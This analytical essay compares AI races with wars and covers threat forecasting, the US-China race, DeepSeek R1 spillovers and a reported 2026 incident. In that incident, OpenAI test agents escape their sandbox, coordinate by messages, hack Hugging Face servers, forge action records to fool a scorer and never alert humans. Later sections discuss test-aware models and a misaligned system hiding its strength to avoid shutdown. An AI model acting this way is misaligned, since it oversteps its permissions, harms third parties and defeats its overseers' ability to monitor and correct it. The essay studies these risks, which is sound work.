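An AI company's research plan can fail because the ideas don't work or the chips arrive late, but no rival has bombed its laboratory. This makes its progress easier to forecast than a military campaign. A planner can correct for ordinary technical delays by looking at past projects, but it is harder to correct for an enemy who will study the plan and attack its weakest point. The absence of such an enemy removes one way for the plan to fail, which weakens the inference from wars to AI races.

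Public releases make an AI race less like the missile gap. American officials in 1959 couldn't test a Soviet missile, but an AI company can test a rival's new model the day it is released, so a company that wrongly believes it is ahead will often find out within months. This check is incomplete because companies keep their newest systems private and AI capability is hard to measure.

Governments also obstruct each other without force. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that no such chokepoint can deny AI to a rival, because a country can combine weaker chips or find workarounds in software. If he is right, the controls delay China without stopping it. In that case, an American official who is sure they will keep China behind is wrongly assuming, a little as Moscow did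 in 2022, that the other side won't adapt.

All this mainly concerns the winning part of the claim to win safely. The lack of an opposing army makes it easier to judge who will win, but no easier to tell whether the winner can control what it has built. A developer could have an excellent record of predicting its rivals' progress and still be badly wrong about its own system, which may itself act as an opponent.

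### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

If AI competitors tend to make the missile-gap error, they should be exaggerating their rivals' strength or ambition. The best-known possible example is the American belief that China is racing to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues dispute this belief, citing among other evidence the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some of these people believe the story and others may be inflating the threat on purpose.

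Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the story of an AI race with China spread. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology companies soon began citing Chinese competition to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on technologies like facial recognition would put the United States behind Chinese competitors. Executives at Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both companies won large defense contracts.

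A financial motive gives people a reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't show that their claims are false. These sources are also less independent than they look. The Transformer article is based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite the same paper, so several confirmations may come from one group of researchers.

On the other side, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which could be true even if China isn't racing now. Lewis rejects the phrase "arms race" but says that China believes it must surpass the United States to restore its former glory. According to a recent commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank, Beijing has also announced draft export controls that may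 signal a retreat from its support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing the goal of leading the world in AI with the goal of reaching superintelligence first. China's published plan is good evidence of the first goal but not of the second. A secret program is possible, but a lack of visible evidence can't count in its favor, as LeMay's argument about the unphotographed areas shows. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

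People can fear a rival too much and still be too sure of finishing first. In the RSIS commentary, Johnson argues that states tend to exaggerate threats from others and overrate their own capabilities, and he expects both errors from the United States and China. President Trump, for example, has said that the United States leads China and everyone else "and will continue to do so", while his administration presents the race as one the country could lose.

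Fear of the rival can also raise the risk of losing control of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that officials who dread falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. If the rival isn't racing, those officials would be taking that risk because they had misjudged the rival.

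### How sabotage would bring back an opponent

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race to AGI. A country may lose the race, it may provoke a war, or humanity may lose control of AI. Losing the race and losing control correspond to the first two parts of winning safely. A war would affect every part, because it would bring back an opponent who uses force.

Rendall and colleagues see several ways the race could lead to war. Faster weapons would give leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some states might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. One side might also fear that the other's AI could soon find its hidden submarines and mobile missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Fearon, whose theory of war appears above, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified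 fear can still make a government quicker to attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would not wait for it to finish. The government could spy on the project, disrupt it with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centers. Since each side could do this to the other, the threat might deter both from trying, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Wang, who then ran Scale AI, had taken out a newspaper advertisement a few weeks earlier, in January 2025, telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", but the strategy he co-wrote implies that a state that tries to win outright may be stopped by force.

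Fearon's theory explains why a bargain might not prevent such an attack. Besides hidden information, he identifies commitment problems, in which states can't trust each other to keep an agreement that both would prefer to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to superintelligence and considers commitment the more serious problem. A country about to gain a decisive advantage can promise not to abuse it, but nobody could enforce the promise afterward. Its rival might then prefer to fight while it still can, even without being overconfident, because poor odds today may be better than the odds it expects later.

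The sabotage argument faces several objections. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program. Bombing would be more likely to do damage, but the leading competitors, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

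Sabotage would therefore matter most near the end of the race, when a developer has the most reason to expect to be first. Suppose a company gives itself an 80% chance of being first if nobody interferes, and there is a 25% chance that a rival state wrecks its project. Its chance of being first is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. To estimate the 25%, the company would have to know what the rival can do to its data centers and how much the rival is willing to risk, the kinds of facts Moscow got wrong about Ukraine.

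## Misaligned systems as opponents in the Hugging Face incident of 2026

An AI developer could face opponents abroad who try to sabotage it, but a misaligned system would be an opponent in its own data center. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have. A missile can explode on the launch pad, but it can't work out what its inspectors are looking for, as a misaligned system might.

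AI systems don't always behave like opponents. Some malfunction like a faulty missile, and an enemy general is a poor comparison for those.

### Three kinds of difficulty

Some faults stay the same however people look for them. Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads X-rays, and it fails on images from an older machine. The failure could kill someone, but any test with enough images from that machine will reveal it.

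Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an earlier agent, a program that chooses its own actions, that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. If the designers close one loophole, further training may lead the agent to another, so reward hacking can adapt to fixes in a way that an ordinary fault does not, although in this case anyone watching could see the boat going in circles.

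A system that conceals its aims would behave well when it expected its developers to notice bad behavior, and differently when it did not. Only a system like this is fully a strategic opponent, because it anticipates people's checks and adapts to them.

These difficulties can overlap. A system that cheats on a test may start hiding the evidence from the grader, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

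### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, with no contact with the other agents and no general access to the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it worked.

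On 8 July agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and they soon reached the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Redwood Research, a safety research group, to reconstruct the next five days in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

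More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began soon took part in it. Many of them wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but METR found that such doubts rarely changed what they did. A few refused. A search of roughly 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions, found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did so.

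Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to the attack the next day.

### What the agents wanted

The agents' goal was much narrower than the damage suggests. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they needed a way to make a cheat look legitimate.

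METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts are compatible, because a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. In both accounts the agents sought a passing score, and neither investigation found evidence of a larger aim.

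The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how an agent had found the flag, so they could have submitted their answers days earlier. They had overestimated the other side, as Americans did when they feared a missile gap, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The incident went beyond ordinary reward hacking because the agents tried to deceive. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries. The fakes that METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In their reasoning, the agents discussed fooling the automated scorer and very rarely discussed fooling people. Their behavior falls somewhere between reward hacking and full strategic opposition, because they anticipated an examiner and adapted to it, but almost always had a machine in mind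 rather than a person.

People disagree about how reassuring this is. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that the agents could easily have been much sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. She considers the incident more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to an AI takeover. The investigation did not cover how the agents would have behaved in other circumstances, so her claim about what they could have done is a judgment. But she has a point about the records, because people read the same transcripts that the agents were learning to falsify, and a technique for fooling the scorer could also fool a person.

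METR's own findings are uncertain for a related reason. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves in six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

### The assumption that failed

OpenAI had assumed that the agents it isolated from one another would stay isolated. In its technical report, it lists unexpected coordination among the causes of the breach and warns other organizations against assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. METR thinks the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

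A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose a sandbox has a 99.9% chance of holding any one agent. If 1,200 agents each try to escape independently, the chance that it holds all of them is 0.999^1,200, or about 30%. If the agents can't communicate, one or two will probably escape. If they can, a single escape may be enough to let everyone out. A developer who measured the 99.9% correctly could therefore still be far too confident about the test as a whole.

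OpenAI also had warnings. An agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made security fixes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses these missed warnings. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not understand the significance of the messages.

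The incident differed somewhat from wars that states enter because of hidden information. OpenAI had a written record of its agents' reasoning, in which they were often explicit about their attempts to cheat, while Russia's planners had no such access to the thinking of Ukrainian commanders. OpenAI also had software that monitors such reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's failure to use the information available to it suggests that better information alone won't correct overconfidence.

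OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" fits its own timeline better than the technical report's description of an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents to coincide. All three had already appeared in training in May, when one agent worked at length on a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible and another left the note asking for help. An unusual combination is also much more likely to occur somewhere when tens of thousands of agents are running.

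The incident is a poor guide to how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary use. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI measured this itself, after it knew what to look for.

### Overconfidence without an enemy

If the main danger from AI is a fault with no hostile intent behind it, AI development should be compared to engineering, not war. Developers could still be badly overconfident, as engineers often are even when they face no enemy.

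Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them, from railways and dams to computer systems. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with Dan Gardner, he reports that 47.9% came in on or under budget. Only 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% met both and delivered the promised benefits. Winning the AI race safely also means succeeding at more than one thing at once.

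The 99.5% of projects that missed a target were not all disasters. A bridge that opens a month late misses its schedule, but the city still gets a bridge. The 0.5% and Lebow's finding that initiators achieved their political goals in about a quarter of wars therefore don't show that building is harder than fighting. Flyvbjerg's data do have one great advantage over the record of wars, because planners write down what they expect and he can compare the forecast with the result. Historians usually have to guess what odds a war leader had in mind.

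His explanations, none of which requires an opponent, also match several of the five sources of overconfidence. Planners are sincerely optimistic, which is motivated belief. Some also understate costs on purpose because a project that looks cheap is more likely to win approval, which is a lopsided incentive. Selection makes the problem worse, since the projects that look best on paper include many whose planners made the largest errors.

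The best reply is that engineers can find indifferent faults and fix them. Two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight in 1954. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights, until the metal cracked after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The manufacturer's earlier tests had suggested a much longer life, partly because the fuselage it used had first gone through a high-pressure test that happened to strengthen the metal. So a test can miss an indifferent fault by accident. But once engineers understood the mistake, they could correct it, and the metal did not adapt to the new tests. Decades of such corrections have made flying extremely safe.

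In Flyvbjerg's data, solar power projects exceed their budgets by 1% on average and nuclear power plants by 120%. He attributes much of the difference to repetition, because builders of a solar farm install the same small unit thousands of times and learn from each one.

AI developers fall between the builders of nuclear plants and the makers of modern airliners. They release models often and can test them millions of times, which gives them far more practice than the builders of a nuclear plant. But each new model has abilities that the last one lacked, so a good record with earlier models may not carry over. An early airliner therefore seems a fairer comparison than a modern one. If so, a developer's claim to control a new system deserves some skepticism even if the system has no aims of its own, and that skepticism should lessen as tests on similar systems accumulate.

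### Why a misaligned system would seem harmless

Testing is much less reassuring if the system is a strategic opponent. States often exaggerate their strength to deter an attack, and a government that believes the bluff will lower its estimate of its own chances. A misaligned system, by contrast, would usually do better to seem obedient, and perhaps less capable than it is, as long as its developers can retrain it or switch it off. If the deception works, the developers raise their estimate of P(control | first). States sometimes hide their strength too, as Japan did before attacking Russia in 1904, so the closest military comparison is with a country preparing a surprise attack.

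Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous. It has a test that safe systems always pass and that catches 90% of systems with an indifferent fault. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose that a dangerous system would recognize the test and behave well, so that the test catches only 10% of such systems. After a pass, the chance of danger is

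0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 18.4%

The developer sees the same result in both cases. If it assumes an indifferent fault but actually has a strategic opponent, it will estimate the danger at 2.4% instead of 18.4%. A second independent test would cut the risk from an indifferent fault to about 0.25%, but it may not help against a strategic opponent, because a system that recognizes one test will probably recognize others like it. Also, if developers retrain or discard every system that visibly misbehaves, the misaligned systems that remain will be the ones that hide their misalignment best.

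Models can recognize some tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognized in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated. The researchers found causal evidence that this recognition made covert actions less common, and they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

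This result mainly weakens the evidence that a developer gets from good behavior in a test, as in the calculation above. It doesn't show that the models had hidden aims, just as a driver who slows down near a police car isn't necessarily planning a crime. It also doesn't show that the training failed, since some of the improvement may be real.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were in a test because they had read the paper describing it, and reading it made them behave worse. They expected the scorer to check for signs of cheating, so they worked on faking signs of honest work. Recognizing a test may therefore lead models to behave well or to cheat better, depending on what they think the examiner wants to see, and a developer who sees only a passing score may not be able to tell which happened.

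### Whether people could bargain with an AI system

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2026) applies the bargaining theory of war to people and artificial general intelligence, not today's models. He argues that both of Fearon's obstacles to a settlement, poor information and commitment problems, are especially likely in this case. AI capabilities are hard to measure, how AI systems work internally is hard for people to interpret, and the two sides analyze information differently.

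Suppose a system correctly estimates that it has a 30% chance of preventing people from shutting it down, while the people, misled by its harmless behavior, put their own chance of success at 95%. The two estimates add up to 125%, so mutual optimism, the excess over 100%, is 25%. If the two sides' combined losses from a conflict would equal 20% of what is at stake, Fearon's condition implies that no peaceful division would satisfy both. If the people correctly estimated their chance at 70%, mutual optimism would be zero and a settlement would exist.

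The commitment problem gives a misaligned system a reason to hide its strength. People who learned how strong the system was could retrain it or shut it down before it grew stronger, and nothing would hold them to a promise not to. On this argument, the system would have encouraged people to enter the conflict overconfident. This is a strong reason to apply the inference from war here, provided that future systems have lasting aims and reason about people in this way.

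The July incident gives little support to that condition. The agents made no demands, had nothing to divide with OpenAI, and seem to have had no goal beyond passing the test. They wrote down their plans, but METR's investigators found the messages and reasoning hard to interpret without much surrounding context, which partly supports Goldstein's point about interpretation. The incident supports his point about measurement more strongly, because OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out what its models could do and learned the most important part of the answer from the attack.

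### What the Trojan horse comparison adds

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) compares the AI race to cities rushing to haul wooden horses through their gates, partly to separate how people behave from what their situation rewards. She imagines champions playing chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, and their effort doesn't make it a chess tournament. Similarly, the fact that companies are racing to build AI doesn't show that speed is their best strategy, even from a selfish point of view. She objects when people use the supposed need to win to justify imposing large risks on others or giving up on coordination.

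Grace's comparison also shows how a competitor can judge its rivals well and still be overconfident about its own system. Each city can see how far its rivals' horses are from their gates, but not what is inside its own horse. Grace adds that with AI, we already know there are agents of some kind inside the horse, but not whether they are loyal.

The comparison with the Trojan horse is too pessimistic in one respect. The Trojans received a finished horse from an enemy who had already chosen the soldiers, whereas AI companies build their own systems, influence the systems' aims through training and can examine them at every stage. Developers therefore have a chance the Trojans never had to discover a problem, though they will probably have to give up some of their lead to use it.

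OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The monitoring relies on current models' tendency to write down their plans, so it will help less if they stop. Cotra warns that later groups of agents could cover their tracks better than the ones in July did.

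## Gains that reach rivals, as with DeepSeek R1

In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20, leaving $60 between them whoever wins. AI development usually increases the total. A company that builds a better model earns money from it, its customers get something useful, and its rivals can learn from it for less than the original discovery cost. These benefits to customers and rivals are called spillovers. A developer who wrongly expects to be first may still do well, while a leader who wrongly expects to win a war usually ends up worse off than at peace.

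### What DeepSeek released

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying the company.

The company also explained its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with V3, a general model that DeepSeek had released the month before, and gave it questions whose answers a computer could check, such as math problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and earned a reward for each correct one. The algorithm then compared each reward with those of the whole group:

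score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Correct answers then score about 1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. This kind of training raised an early version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high school math competition.

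The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. On a test of factual knowledge, o1 scored 47% and R1 scored 30%. OpenAI reported the o1 scores itself, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from China.

### What DeepSeek borrowed and what others took from it

DeepSeek built on a good deal of American work. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount. They consider OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the most important spillover. OpenAI kept o1's methods secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked and pursued it with much less risk. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1.

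Early in 2024, before o1 came out, DeepSeek's researchers published the algorithm that compares answers within a group, so the four months between o1 and R1 don't measure how long DeepSeek took to copy o1. The algorithm is a simpler version of one that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, so part of R1 came from older American work that was never secret.

How much DeepSeek took directly from OpenAI's models is less clear. *DeepSeek-R1* states that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that the company did not include them on purpose. V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, which could result from either accidental or deliberate copying. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly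 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusation comes from a competitor, but it is specific enough to take seriously.

Rivals soon learned from DeepSeek in turn. DeepSeek used about 800,000 training examples, most of them reasoning generated during R1's development, to train six smaller models, two based on Meta's Llama and four on Alibaba's Qwen. Meta reportedly set up war rooms to work out DeepSeek's techniques. By September 2025, R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek also submitted its work for peer review in the journal Nature. One reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand".

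Downloads are a poor measure of economic value. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too sweeping, but the paper may be right that the knowledge mattered more than the product. It finds that newer Chinese models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that customers pay American companies for. Hugging Face used another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

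### What R1 cost

DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to Stratechery, DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. The two figures add up to about $5.9 million. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated a similar cost of $5.3 million for the main phase of V3's training. But it used DeepSeek's own figures for training speed and the amount of data, so its estimate supports DeepSeek's arithmetic more than the figures DeepSeek started from.

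The dispute is mostly about what these figures leave out. DeepSeek acknowledged that its figure for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments. The investor Gavin Baker wrote on X that this made the $6 million price misleading, according to Fortune. He argued that a lab could train such a model for $6 million only if it had already spent hundreds of millions on research. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers, which were not only for R1, cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate.

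The reported and disputed figures are compatible because they measure different things. Training a model costs far less than building the lab that developed it. A rival that wants to catch up with the leaders needs something like the whole lab, while a business that only wants to use R1 can download it without paying for any of the training. Benefiting from spillovers therefore costs users less than it costs rivals trying to catch up.

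### How markets and governments reacted

Investors sold technology stocks in January 2025 because they worried that cheaper models would threaten the dominance of companies such as Nvidia, according to CTV News. Heise's *Deepseek-R1* describes a crash in Nvidia's share price and crisis meetings at rival AI companies. Many investors had apparently assumed that being ahead would bring a lasting benefit, the third part of winning safely, and R1 made them less sure. American technology firms have still committed more than $500 billion a year to AI for 2025 to 2027, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief.

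The US government continued to treat AI as a race. Six months after taking office, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", and the United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips. R1 was at most one reason for this policy, because President Trump had ordered officials in his first days in office to remove obstacles to AI development.

The opinion piece argues that the chip restrictions are becoming less effective because China's lag has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. It gives no source for those figures, and nobody can observe how large the lag would have been without the restrictions.

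### How far open models lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmark tests into one score.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulations that reflected the uncertainty in the scores. This test is lenient, and the average lag would have been six months if they had required the open model's estimated score to be higher.

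Scores differed by 8 points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. So the gap can be estimated at four months or more than eight, depending on how one converts points into time.

Epoch AI says the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public ones, and closed companies keep some of their best models private. The newsletter Interconnects objects that the index gives an incomplete picture because it uses simple, standard setups and leaves out the coding tools that companies train their models for.

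The lag between open and closed models also differs from the lag between China and the United States. OpenAI and Google have released open models, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. An American company's closest rival is usually another American company with a closed model, and that rival may be only weeks behind.

### Whether second best is good enough

The economist Jason Furman argues that coming second will matter little to most people. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?*, an interview from September 2026, he compares frontier models to cars that keep getting faster. A racing driver cares whether a car can do 300 or 500 miles an hour, but most drivers never need either speed. He also points out that people joined Facebook because others were on it, whereas a ChatGPT user loses nothing if a friend prefers Claude. That makes it harder for an early leader to keep its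 customers. He expects the wider economic effects for a country to depend more on how people use AI at work than on who built the best model first.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that every developed country now has electricity, cars and computers, regardless of who had them first. The article allows one major exception, an AI system that improves itself so fast that a lead of a few months becomes a decisive advantage. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, because most technologies bring diminishing returns and an AI system would still need more hardware and electricity.

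Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips. They attribute this to factories, large investments and know-how that is hard to write down. AI depends more on ideas, which spread through published papers, access to competitors' models and researchers who change jobs. But AI also needs advanced chips, so an advantage in hardware could outlast one in algorithms.

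Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work". In these fields, a system's value depends on how it compares with the opponent's. If an attacker's model can find 100 flaws in a bank's software and the bank's model finds and fixes 90 of them, the attacker still has ten ways in.

Open models also lag in cybersecurity, though estimates vary. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The American government's testing center, CAISI, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM 5.3. These estimates come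 from different tests, so they don't show whether the lag is growing again.

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. But a model half a year behind can already do harm. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM 5.3 study Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Being first protects a country only if it repairs its software before the next model catches up.

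The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues instead that the armed forces need tested and well-integrated models more than the newest ones. It reports that the American military can take over a year to approve a model. If so, a four-month lead in the laboratory could disappear before soldiers were able to use the model. This argument applies better to logistics and equipment than to a contest between hackers, so Furman's exception still holds.

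A second-place company may also fare worse than a second-place country. Furman warns that if competition drives prices down and AI companies can't make a profit, stock prices would fall and parts of the credit system would be in trouble. Low prices help customers but hurt a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centers.

### Who joins when second place pays

If coming second is worthwhile, people can join the race without expecting to win it. Suppose that competing costs 40 units and being first brings in 100. If p is the chance of being first and S is what the runner-up receives, competing is worthwhile when

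100p + S(1 − p) > 40

If the runner-up gets nothing, only competitors who give themselves more than a 40% chance of winning will join. If the runner-up gets 30, that minimum falls to about 14%. In a war, the loser may have to give up land or power as well as paying for the fighting. If the loser gives up 30, the minimum rises to about 54%. Formal models of the AI race also include the difference between the first and second prizes as a parameter.

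Spillovers therefore weaken selection as a source of overconfidence. A state that starts a war has usually had to be very optimistic about winning, but an AI company may have joined the race with modest hopes of being first. Its decision to join is thus weaker evidence that it overestimates its chances on the first part of winning safely, which is being first. The company may still sound confident in public to reassure its investors.

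The prospect of sharing in a winner's gains won't attract a company that expects people to lose control of AI, so the companies that join the race still tend to be those more optimistic about control. But some worried developers join because they fear that less careful rivals will build the technology anyway.

### Spending a lead on safety

Even if second place is comfortable, a long lead helps a developer who plans to use part of it for safety work, as Aschenbrenner proposed.

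Suppose this safety work would delay the leader by six months. A leader that was 12 months ahead would still be six months ahead, but one that was four months ahead would have to fall two months behind or cut the work by a third. Spillovers shorten the lead, so they make it harder to be both first and safe. A developer that counts on 12 months and gets four will have overestimated P(control | first), even if its estimate of the work needed was right.

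Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this problem and urged American labs to guard their secrets much better. Arbel and Tokson doubt that they can, because private companies keep their models in networked data centers and often lack defenses against skilled government hackers. Better security would help against theft, but competitors learned from o1 even though OpenAI did not explain its methods. A company could prevent that kind of learning only by keeping its product off the market.

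Safety methods can spread too. If the leader found a reliable way to control advanced AI, rivals could adopt it, and it would matter less who finished first. This is an advantage over war, in which neither side wants to make the other's army safer. But rivals have more reason to copy abilities than precautions, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that further training could compromise the model's protections. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, by retrying a few times.

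Astral Codex Ten agrees that if some developers knew how to align AI, it would be good for them to finish ahead of those who didn't care. According to the article, nobody knew how at the time. Until someone does, a lead gives developers time to look for an answer but doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

### Revenue before the hardest tests

A government that starts a war takes losses from the first day and sees gains, if any, only at the end. AI companies earn revenue much earlier. In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, a year's revenue at the current rate of sales, above $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month. The figure comes from industry analysts, not audited accounts.

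That much revenue is good evidence that customers find today's models useful, but weak evidence that anyone can control a far more capable system. Developers who confidently go ahead earn money long before the largest risks are tested, while those who hold back lose sales at once. Early revenue therefore makes incentives more lopsided than they usually are in war, and people can mistake it for feedback about safety.

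Spillovers add to the pressure to sell early. If a company with a four-month lead spends those four months testing a new model, a comparable one may be free to download by the time the company is ready to release its own.

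## Shared catastrophe in two formal models

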